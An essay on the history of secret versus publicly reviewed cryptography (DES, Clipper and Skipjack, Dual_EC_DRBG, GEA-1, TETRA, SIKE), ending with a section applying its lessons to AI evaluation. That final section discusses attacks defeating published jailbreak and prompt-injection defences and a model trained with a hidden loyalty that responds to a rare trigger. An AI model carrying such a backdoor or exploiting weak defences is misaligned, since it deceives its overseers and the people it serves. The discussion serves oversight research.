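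The government published all of DES, so anyone could study it. The cipher takes a message 64 bits at a time, splits each block in half and puts it through 16 rounds of scrambling. Each round mixes part of the key into one half and passes the result through eight substitution tables, called S-boxes, which replace every six bits with four. The rest of the cipher is regular enough to break with ordinary algebra, so the security of DES depends heavily on the numbers in the tables.

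Nobody explained publicly how the designers had chosen those numbers. IBM said that the NSA's testing had turned up sensitive information, and that the agency had asked IBM not to discuss it. Critics, including David Kahn, the best-known independent historian of codes, suspected that the tables hid a trap door, a weakness that would let the NSA read messages at will.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) found that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient and had indirectly helped with the S-boxes, but had not tampered with the design. The full study was classified, so critics had to trust the conclusion without seeing most of the evidence. The summary also left out the NSA's attempt to get a 48-bit key.

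### An attack known sixteen years early

Around 1990 two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published a powerful new method of attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the target's machine to encrypt two messages that differ in a chosen way. The machine mixes the same unknown key bits into both, so the key cancels out when the attacker compares them, leaving a known difference between the inputs to an S-box. If some output differences are unusually common, the attacker can predict a pattern of differences through many rounds. A pair of messages that fits the prediction reveals information about the key.

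In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, Biham and Shamir broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. They could break versions with up to 15 rounds faster than by brute force. They later extended the attack to all 16 rounds, but it needed too many chosen messages to be practical.

The S-boxes were the main reason. Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, revealed that the designers had known about the method by 1974 and had built the cipher to resist it. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) lists the rules they followed. For any given difference between two inputs to an S-box, there are 32 possible input pairs and 16 possible output differences. If the outputs were spread evenly, each output difference would occur twice. IBM allowed none to occur more than eight times, so a prediction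 of one S-box's output difference is right at most a quarter of the time.

The attacker's best pattern involves three neighbouring tables in every second round. It gets through all three with this probability:

7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32 ≈ 1/234

The pattern has to hold across 12 rounds, so it has to succeed six times. The chance of that is about one in 234⁶, or one in 160 trillion, which matches the number of chosen messages Biham and Shamir estimated they would need. If the target's machine encrypted a million messages every second, the attack would take about five years.

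Coppersmith had helped design the tables and wanted to clear them of suspicion, but the tables were public, so anyone could check that they followed the rules. Some outsiders had already worked out several of the rules from the tables. It is less clear who deserves credit for the defence. Coppersmith attributes it to IBM's team, while according to the NSA's history, the agency helped strengthen the tables.

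IBM kept quiet after discussions with the NSA. According to Coppersmith, publishing the design rules would have revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers and gave the United States an advantage over other countries. Secret knowledge made DES stronger, and the people who held it were about 16 years ahead of the public.

Their silence also had drawbacks. In 1988, an early form of the same idea broke FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. FEAL's designers might have avoided the weakness if IBM had published the idea in 1974. Users of DES could not tell for 17 years whether someone had strengthened the tables or sabotaged them. The critics' suspicion of sabotage was wrong but reasonable, because both explanations fitted what they could see.

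The designers of DES, working in secret, didn't foresee linear cryptanalysis, which the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui developed in the early 1990s. It needed only about a tenth as much text as the differential attack and didn't require the attacker to choose the messages. Coppersmith recalled that one of IBM's rules had helped DES resist this attack, but that a stronger rule the team hadn't used would have helped more. The attack was still harder to carry out than brute force.

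### Fifty-six bits

The critics were right about their other complaint, that the key was too short. A 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶ possible values, about 72 quadrillion. At a workshop NBS held in August 1976, its officials said their existing machines would take 17,000 years to try them all. Most participants expected that a special machine costing $10 million to $12 million could do it in six months to ten years. One scientist thought a $72 million machine could do it in a day by 1990.

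In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, won a public codebreaking contest with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The machine tested 88 billion keys a second and found the right one after 56 hours, which was somewhat lucky because it had tried only about a quarter of the keys. *The Current State of DES* (Dr. Dobb's Journal, 1998) put the average search at four and a half days.

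The same speed gives an idea of what the bargaining over key length was worth:

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at 88 billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 48 bits, which the NSA wanted | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 53 minutes |
| 56 bits, the compromise | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9.5 days |
| 64 bits, the length before the bargaining | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 6.6 years |
| 128 bits, the shortest key in the standard that replaced DES | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 10²⁰ years |

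EFF built the machine because American officials had been claiming that breaking a single DES message would take months and a network of computers worth millions of dollars. The group was campaigning against the government's encryption policy, but people didn't have to trust it to believe the result, because it had solved a puzzle set by someone else and published the complete design so that others could build the machine. In January 1999 the machine and nearly 100,000 ordinary computers found another key in 22 hours and 15 minutes, according to EFF's *Cracking DES*.

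Most of the scientists the Senate committee consulted in the late 1970s thought DES would be secure enough for at least five to ten years, and no public evidence contradicts that. But people used it for much longer. Richard George, who had helped to evaluate DES for the NSA, said in Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011) that the evaluators hadn't expected it to last so long, so nobody had planned for a longer key. Many users extended its life by encrypting each message three times, until a new standard began to replace it in 2001.

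Officials also gave the public a misleading account of the key. In 1979 Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, called the accusation that the agency had weakened DES "totally false". Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014) contrasts his denial with the declassified history of the 48-bit proposal. Inman later acknowledged that the agency had wanted a cipher that would protect companies from their competitors but not from a country determined to break it. EFF's DES-cracking machine was the first unclassified one, and the public doesn't know whether the NSA had built its own years earlier.

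### A discovery made twice

Any cipher like DES requires the sender and the recipient to share a key before they can communicate. If each pair in a group of 1,000 people needs its own key, someone has to deliver 499,500 keys safely. Distributing keys was a constant problem for armies in the 1960s, and people generally assumed it was unavoidable.

James Ellis, who worked for the branch of GCHQ that protects British communications, began to doubt that secure communication required a shared secret after reading a wartime report from the Bell telephone company. The report proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line and then subtract it, which an eavesdropper could not do. Ellis realised that a shared secret might be unnecessary if the recipient took part in the encryption. He recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that the theoretical proof came to him in bed one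 night and took a few minutes. He wrote it up for his colleagues in 1970.

A practical method took until November 1973. Cocks (1973), in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, proposed that the recipient multiply two large prime numbers and send the sender only the product. With tiny primes, the steps are:

1. The recipient picks 5 and 7 and sends their product, 35.
2. To send the message 2, the sender raises 2 to the power 35, divides by 35 and sends the remainder, which is 18.
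3. The recipient uses the two primes to work out that the power 11 reverses the process. Raising 18 to the power 11 and dividing by 35 leaves a remainder of 2.

An eavesdropper who knows only 35 and 18 has to find the primes. That is easy for 35, but nobody has published a practical way to do it on ordinary computers when the primes are hundreds of digits long. In January 1974 another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, described a different method, and he later described a simpler one that lets two people create a shared key over an open line.

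GCHQ apparently made little use of any of this. The equipment of the time was one obstacle. Williamson (1976), in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, estimated that a small computer would need about five minutes to produce 1,600 bits of key. But those bits were enough for 28 DES keys, and he thought the idea was already feasible. He worried more that he had no proof the method was secure. He had come to doubt the whole theory, lacked the mathematics to understand some relevant published work, and asked colleagues to tell him if they found a flaw.

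Academics made the same discoveries without knowing about GCHQ's work. In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the general idea of public-key encryption and the method for creating a shared key. The following year Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, then at MIT, produced RSA, a scheme very close to Cocks's. After *Scientific American* described it in August 1977, 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report.

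The Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* credits the 1976 paper with ideas that underlie most of the internet's regular security protocols. One of them was the digital signature, which proves who sent a message. Ellis doesn't claim that GCHQ invented it. Online shopping and banking depend on these methods to protect payments and check that a website is genuine.

Ellis defended the secrecy, arguing that cryptography is most valuable when potential enemies know as little as possible about it. The journalist Duncan Campbell disagreed in *Going to war over prime numbers* (1999), pointing out that an academic with Williamson's doubts could have asked the best mathematicians anywhere. Secrecy also kept the idea from other parts of the defence world. A leading American designer of equipment for checking arms control treaties first learned of digital signatures from *Scientific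 American*. By 1986, monitoring devices around a Soviet nuclear test site were using RSA.

GCHQ's claim to have invented public-key encryption first is probably sound. Diffie accepted it, and the NSA history independently records that the RSA technique was known in secret several years before it became public. But GCHQ made the claim only in 1997 and at first released electronic copies rather than original papers, which historians of mathematics found unsatisfactory because they couldn't rule out later changes.

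### Attempts to restrict open research

The NSA didn't welcome the academics' success. Its staff had reviewed Rivest's application for a government research grant, but the wording was so general that they hadn't realised what the research might lead to.

In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, the engineering society that had published Diffie and Hellman's paper. He gave only his home address and warned that publishing research on encryption might break the law on exporting weapons. Hellman and two students were due to present new work at a conference at Cornell University that October. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal but, as Hellman remembered it, warned that the university couldn't go to jail for him. The students stood on stage while Hellman gave their talks, and nobody was prosecuted. The Senate committee later concluded that Meyer had acted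 on his own.

Stanford Magazine reports that Hellman had earlier asked the NSA which subjects to avoid, and that its staff wouldn't tell him. Researchers couldn't steer clear of those subjects without knowing what they were.

The government did have some power to keep inventions secret. In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, to keep his encryption device secret or risk two years in prison. The order gave no reason and no end date. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, recounts that the government withdrew this order and a similar one against three engineers in Seattle within months, after protests.

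Inman first tried to get a new law. His staff drafted a bill to create a board that could restrict sensitive cryptographic information for up to five years, and offenders would have faced up to five years in prison. The bill would have brought cryptography closer to the "born secret" rule for nuclear weapons, but it never got serious consideration. In January 1979, in the first public speech by an NSA director, Inman warned of "serious dangers" if cryptographic knowledge spread without control.

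He then turned to persuasion. In 1981 a group of academics, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the agency when they submitted them to journals. An author who disagreed with the agency could appeal to a committee of five, of whom the agency would choose only two. The author could still ignore the committee's decision. Hellman supported the plan. Davida voted against it because he feared that a voluntary system would become compulsory.

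The scheme turned out to be mild. According to Wallerstein, the NSA had handled about 46 papers by 1982 and objected to only two, settling both cases to everyone's satisfaction. The agency still worried that a major breakthrough might slip past it. The scheme was also easier to run because the field was small, with only a few dozen researchers publishing fewer than 100 papers a year.

It lasted about a decade and then, in Inman's words, "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. Export controls lasted longer. In 1998 EFF published its machine's design only on paper, because posting it on the internet might have been a crime.

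Inman, who had sought the restrictions, later said that foreign governments had adopted the new methods more slowly than he had feared, so the damage to intelligence had been less severe. Asked whether he would make the same choices again, he said he would have been more interested in how quickly researchers could make encryption available to protect companies and the government. Outsiders can't check his estimate of the damage because most records of what the NSA could read are still secret.

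## Secretly designed ciphers and standards under outside examination

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced a new cipher for civilian use as an alternative to DES. The NSA had designed it and wanted to keep it secret, so the government invited five outside experts to inspect it and report their conclusions. A year later a researcher who had never seen the cipher found a weakness in the system around it. In 1998 the government published the cipher, so anyone could try to break it. The case allows an unusually direct comparison of cleared review with public review.

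### The Clipper chip

AT&T announced a device in 1992 that encrypted phone calls with DES. Blaze recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that officials feared criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps, and persuaded the company to switch to a new chip called Clipper. The chip contained Skipjack, an NSA cipher with an 80-bit key, and a mechanism called key escrow, which let police with a court order decrypt the calls.

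Two Clipper phones first agree on a session key for the call. Before either chip will decrypt anything, it must receive a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF, which has three parts:

- the serial number of the sending chip (32 bits);
- the session key, encrypted with a second key unique to that chip (80 bits);
- a check value (16 bits).

The sending chip encrypts the whole block with a "family key" that all Clipper chips share. Police who tap the call can undo that layer and read the serial number. Two government agencies each hold half of every chip's unique key, and the police can recover the session key by combining the halves.

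The scheme works only if callers can't send a false LEAF. But the receiving chip doesn't have the other chip's unique key, so it can test only the LEAF's check value, not whether the LEAF contains the right session key.

The government classified Skipjack because anyone who knew the cipher could build a device that used it without the LEAF, and because publishing the design would reveal techniques from the ciphers that protect military secrets. When the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the successor to NBS, approved the standard in February 1994, it recorded complaints from three industry organisations and 164 individuals that they had too little information to comment fully.

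### What the five reviewers concluded

The reviewers met the NSA's staff for three days in June 1993 and three in July, and kept working in between. A week after the second meeting, Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993), in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*, found no significant risk that anyone would break Skipjack by a method faster than brute force, or by brute force in the next 30 to 40 years.

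The brute-force estimate was based on key length, which is 24 bits greater in Skipjack than in DES. If the cost of computing halves every 18 months, it would take 24 × 1.5 = 36 years for an attack on Skipjack to cost as little as an attack on DES did in 1993. The estimate has held up well. At the speed of the machine EFF built in 1998 to crack DES, trying every Skipjack key would take about 435,000 years.

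Ruling out faster methods was harder. The reviewers acknowledged that a full evaluation would take many years of work, so they mostly examined how the NSA had evaluated the cipher. Dozens of NSA evaluators had tried to break it, many of them for at least a year. The reviewers also analysed the structure themselves and ran statistical tests, which NSA staff helped program on an NSA supercomputer. The government had chosen all five reviewers, one of whom worked at AT&T on the phone device that used the chip. All five had security clearances, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

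The President had offered outsiders access only to the cipher, not to the whole system. Brickell and his colleagues thought this too narrow, because a good cipher doesn't protect anyone if the surrounding system is weak. They extended their review, and the NSA briefed them on the LEAF. But parts of the escrow system were still being designed, so they left their judgement of it to a final report, which apparently never appeared. The panel therefore neither approved the LEAF nor warned the public about it.

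### What Matt Blaze found without seeing the cipher

Blaze was a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Labs. After he and a colleague posted a fair-minded summary of an NSA briefing online, the agency invited him to its headquarters and lent him prototypes of a new escrow device, a card that plugged into a computer. He asked to publish his results, and the NSA agreed. He was therefore less of an outsider than most people who attack AI models today, although he chose his own research question.

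Blaze wanted to know what stopped people from using Skipjack without a valid LEAF. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) describes how he sent altered LEAFs to the card and recorded which ones it accepted. The card rejected LEAFs with a single changed bit and LEAFs reused from an earlier session, so he concluded that the check value depended on the current session key and the rest of the LEAF.

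But 16 bits allow only 65,536 values, so a random 128-bit string has a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing the check. A user could try random strings on their own card until one passed, then send it with their message. The recipient's chip would accept it and decrypt the message normally. Police who opened the false LEAF would find a meaningless serial number and key.

Each attempt took about 38 milliseconds, so a search would take 42 minutes on average. That is too long to wait at the start of a phone call but acceptable for many emails and stored files. Sixty cards working together would need less than 45 seconds. Two people who both wanted to evade wiretaps could skip the search. In several of the cipher's standard modes, the recipient's card could generate a LEAF and feed it back to itself, so the sender never had to transmit one.

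The attack did not expose anyone's messages. It defeated the feature that justified keeping the cipher secret and selling it only in tamper-resistant chips.

NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* said on June 2, 1994 that the designers had accepted that a determined user could get around the feature. An accompanying fact sheet (NIST, 1994) added that they had fully understood such attacks when they first designed the chip. Industry had opposed any check value and would accept a LEAF of at most 128 bits. The serial number had grown from 25 to 32 bits to allow for several manufacturers, which left 16 bits for the check value.

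That explanation is only partly convincing, because Blaze had suggested a way to fit a 32-bit checksum into the same space. The LEAF would carry only 64 bits of the encrypted session key, and the police could find the other 16 by trial in a few seconds. A forger with one card would then need about five years on average instead of 42 minutes.

Outsiders either found a problem the designers had missed or told the public about one the designers had kept to themselves. They didn't need the secret parts of the design to spot it. The size of the check value was public, and Blaze, who used the prototype to prove the weakness, credits Ken Shirriff with pointing it out on an internet forum in January 1994.

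The New York Times put the finding at the top of its front page. The NSA added safeguards to the production version of the card. *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*, by Frankel and Yung, described further attacks on Clipper and other escrow designs. But Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed anyway, because it required special hardware just as encryption in software was becoming almost free, and because a government database of keys would attract thieves. By early 1996 AT&T had sold only 10,000 to 15,000 of its secure phone devices, some of them without a Clipper chip.

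### Skipjack after declassification

In June 1998 the NSA declassified the Skipjack encryption algorithm to help companies develop affordable security products. It was the first time the agency had released such an algorithm, according to the Department of Defense's *Encryption Formulas Declassified* (1998).

One day after Skipjack appeared online, Eli Biham, Adi Shamir and three colleagues reported in *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* (1998) that, after several hours of work, they could break a version with 16 of the cipher's 32 rounds faster than by brute force. A week later, they could break a slightly simplified version of the cipher with 512 chosen messages and about a million steps, according to *Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1998).

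Within a year they reached 31 rounds with a new technique based on impossible differentials. Ordinary differential cryptanalysis relies on likely results, whereas this one looks for a result that can never occur. If a guessed key would produce that result, the guess must be wrong, and the attacker can discard it. The attack on 31 rounds was only slightly faster than trying every key, and nobody has published a practical attack on all 32 rounds.

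So the cleared reviewers were right about the cipher. The public could not have learned from their report that the cipher would withstand the new attack by only one round. The narrow margin isn't necessarily a mistake, since the NSA may have known the technique and chosen the number of rounds accordingly. Academics gained a new method from the exercise, and designers have since used it to test many other ciphers.

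| | Cleared panel, 1993 | Blaze, 1994 | Academics, from 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they could see | The cipher, the NSA's evaluation and briefings on the LEAF | Public documents, and a prototype's inputs and outputs | The cipher |
| Main question | Is Skipjack strong? | Can users avoid the LEAF? | Is Skipjack strong? |
| What they could publish | Their conclusions, but not the cipher | Everything they found | Everything they found |
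| Result | No significant risk | Yes, in about 42 minutes | Attacks on up to 31 of 32 rounds |

The panel and Blaze answered different questions, so the case doesn't prove that uncleared people make better examiners. Any of the five reviewers could have calculated how long it takes to guess a 16-bit number. The panel's weaknesses were its narrow assignment and its reporting before the escrow system was ready to judge. Critics could also discount its findings. In USACM (1994), a group of computing experts that included two of the five reviewers acknowledged that the review had been limited in scope and that Blaze's discovery had added to public scepticism about classified designs.

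### A public standard with a suspected back door

Publishing a design doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on a warning about it. Encryption keys depend on random numbers, and an eavesdropper who can predict those numbers can often reconstruct the keys. In 2006 NIST recommended four methods for generating random numbers, including Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had designed.

The method uses two published points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying such a point by a number is easy, but working backwards from the result to the number is not practical. The generator runs like this:

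1. It multiplies P by its current secret number to get a new number, r.
2. It multiplies Q by r and outputs most of the result.
3. It multiplies P by r to get its next secret number.

Suppose someone knows a number d for which P = d × Q. Multiplying the output point by d gives d × r × Q, which equals r × P, so that person can use one output to work out the generator's next secret number and everything that follows. The generator leaves out 16 bits of each output, but an attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities. Whoever chose P and Q could have picked them in a way that let them know d, and nobody else could tell whether they had.

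Two employees of the Canadian company Certicom described this possibility in a patent application in January 2005. In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained it at a cryptography conference. They were careful not to accuse anyone, since they couldn't know whether the NSA had kept such a number. That November the security writer Bruce Schneier advised people not to use the generator under any circumstances.

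NIST kept the generator in the standard for six more years. RSA Security, a company founded by the inventors of the RSA method, had made it the default in a widely used software toolkit in 2004 and kept it as the default. In September 2013 the New York Times reported that documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. Within days NIST advised against using the generator, and RSA Security soon told its customers the same. Reuters reported in December that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million under a contract that made the generator the default. The company denied knowingly weakening its products. NIST removed the generator from its draft recommendations in April 2014.

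The published warning still helped those who listened. The generator was slow and had other known defects, so many developers avoided it. A bug stopped the OpenSSL version from working, and apparently nobody noticed until December 2013, which suggests that nobody had been using it. But the warning concerned a suspicion that only the NSA could confirm or disprove, and neither NIST nor RSA Security had to respond. In 2015 Michael Wertheimer, a former NSA research director, called the agency's failure to drop its support for the generator after the 2007 warning "regrettable".

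Someone other than the designer can also take over a hidden weakness. The network equipment maker Juniper Networks used the same generator in its firewalls, with its own value for Q. In 2012 someone secretly replaced that value in Juniper's code. An academic team led by Stephen Checkoway later showed that whoever chose the new value could have decrypted customers' private connections. Juniper disclosed the unauthorised code in December 2015, about three years after the change.

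### Secret ciphers in phones and radios

Weaknesses in ciphers with secret designs took much longer to become public. European telecoms engineers designed the cipher GEA-1 in 1998 to protect early mobile internet traffic. It has a 64-bit key, but *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (Beierle et al., 2021) showed that an attacker has to search only about 2⁴⁰ possibilities, about 17 million times fewer than the 2⁶⁴ possible keys. EFF's machine could have tested 2⁴⁰ DES keys in 12 seconds.

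The researchers got the design of GEA-1 from an anonymous source. The cipher's weakness came from how two of its three internal registers worked together. The researchers generated a million random alternatives, and none came close to being as weak, so they concluded that the designers had weakened the cipher on purpose. ETSI, the European standards body responsible for it, confirmed that it had limited the cipher's strength to comply with export rules. In 2013, ETSI had told manufacturers to stop including GEA-1, but the researchers still found it in several later phones, including the iPhone 8.

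TETRA is a radio system from the 1990s that police, emergency services and some armed forces use in more than 100 countries. ETSI showed TETRA's ciphers only to companies that signed a confidentiality agreement. Carlo Meijer, Wouter Bokslag and Jos Wetzels of the Dutch firm Midnight Blue extracted the ciphers from a Motorola radio and published their findings in July 2023, about a year and a half after they first warned the Dutch authorities. One cipher, TEA1, had an 80-bit key that the radio reduced to 32 bits, so an ordinary laptop could try every possible key in about a minute.

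ETSI objected to the term "back door" and again cited export controls. The researchers found no comparable flaw in TEA2, the cipher reserved for European public safety services, which fits the export-control explanation. But a power company that bought TEA1 radios to protect its network might not have known how weak their encryption was. In November 2023 ETSI decided to publish the ciphers.

In August 2025 the firm reported on an extra layer of encryption that some TETRA users add for especially sensitive calls. In the radio it studied, one version cut a 128-bit key to 56 bits, the length of a DES key. The firm also reported that the official fix for one of its earlier findings didn't work. Publishing those findings had given the firm and others a reason to check the fix, which a confidential report might not have done.

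### An open design that failed after eleven years

Public review can also miss a fatal flaw for years. SIKE, a method for agreeing on encryption keys, was designed to resist attacks by future quantum computers. Cryptographers had published the underlying scheme in 2011, and SIKE entered NIST's open competition for new standards in 2017. Microsoft offered a $50,000 prize for breaking a small version. On July 5, 2022, NIST advanced SIKE to a fourth round.

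Twenty-five days later Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium posted an attack that recovered a key in about an hour on a single processor core, without a quantum computer. The attack relied on a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani had published in 1997, but few cryptographers knew that area of mathematics well enough to see the connection. SIKE's designers soon accepted that nobody should use it.

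The open process kept the damage small. NIST had not yet made SIKE a standard, and when Google and Cloudflare tested it on real web traffic in 2019, they combined it with conventional encryption as a precaution. If an agency had secretly adopted the same scheme in 2011, its own experts might also have missed the theorem, and Castryck and Decru could not have warned them because they would not have seen the scheme.

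| System | Design | Time until someone publicly reported the weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Clipper's LEAF | Partly secret | 9 months |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | Published | About 1 year after NIST's recommendation |
| SIKE | Published | 11 years after the underlying scheme |
| GEA-1 | Secret | 23 years |
| TEA1 | Secret | More than 25 years |

The pattern favours publication, but five cases are too few to measure its effect. All five are also failures that came to light, so the table can't include secret ciphers whose flaws no outsider has found, or flaws that secret reviewers repaired in time, as the NSA's evaluators did several times while designing Skipjack.

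### Does the comparison with AI hold?

Some AI researchers apply the lesson to their own field. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tell people who build defences for AI models to assume that attackers know how those defences work. They cite Kerckhoffs and note that security experts have rejected the opposite assumption for over a century.

Later evidence supports the idea that designers overlook weaknesses in their own work. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. Several members of the team worked for leading AI developers, so skilled insiders can also find such weaknesses. But the team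 could attack other people's defences only because the designers had published them.

The cipher cases suggest that secrecy can also keep users from learning about weaknesses that designers already know. SIKE's designers were surprised by its weakness. But Clipper's designers knew about the short check value, according to NIST, ETSI admitted that it had deliberately limited GEA-1 and TEA1, and the Snowden documents suggest that Dual_EC_DRBG was also weakened deliberately. These organisations would have learned little from more internal testing, but their users needed someone who was free to tell them about the weaknesses. A classified AI project with excellent testers could have the same problem if its leaders chose to accept a fault or build one in.

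In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argue that AI researchers have borrowed their views on disclosure from computer security, where publishing a flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, and that this can't be assumed for AI. Which side benefits more depends on whether attackers would have found the information anyway and whether defenders can act on it. A software company can usually repair a program, but society may have no quick defence against a new way to make a pathogen.

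This objection is strong when applied to releasing a dangerous model. A downloaded cipher lets someone hide messages, whereas a person with unrestricted use of a model like Mythos Preview could have attacked thousands of computers before anyone repaired them. Officials made similar predictions about strong encryption, and Admiral Inman later thought the damage had been less severe than he feared, but his experience is weak evidence about a technology that can carry out attacks by itself.

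Cryptographers also agree on what counts as a failure. An attack on Skipjack succeeds if it finds the key with less work than trying all 2⁸⁰ possibilities, and any specialist can check the claim. AI models have no such test. In June 2026, experts who knew about the report on Fable 5 disagreed about whether it described a jailbreak, and reasonable people can differ on where politeness becomes flattery. An outsider's report on a model may therefore be less conclusive than an attack on a cipher.

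The same vagueness makes it harder to rely on a small cleared panel. Five people could reach a sound verdict on Skipjack in about five weeks because they had one well-defined question and decades of NSA research to draw on. Nobody could give a similar panel a complete list of the ways a frontier model might fail, so its members would have to decide for themselves where to look.

A model's weights don't fit neatly into Kerckhoffs's distinction between a system and its key. Unlike a stolen key, stolen weights stay useful to the thief even after the developer trains a new model. This is a good reason to guard the weights more closely than a cipher's design, and a developer can do so while still letting outsiders study how the model behaves. Blaze needed only a device he could query. He didn't learn how Skipjack worked, and the cipher was still secret after he published his paper.

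Query access doesn't expose every flaw, though. To find the weaknesses in GEA-1 and TEA1, researchers needed the designs, which they got from an anonymous source and by taking a radio apart. A loyalty deliberately trained into a model would probably resemble those weaknesses more than Clipper's short check value. Users might discover it with a lucky question, as they did with Grok's hidden instruction, but a careful saboteur would make it respond only to a rare trigger. Finding it could then take an examiner with the weights, the training records and the freedom to publish an unwelcome conclusion. The Skipjack reviewers had comparable access to the cipher and could publish their verdict, but other cryptographers had to wait five years to check it.
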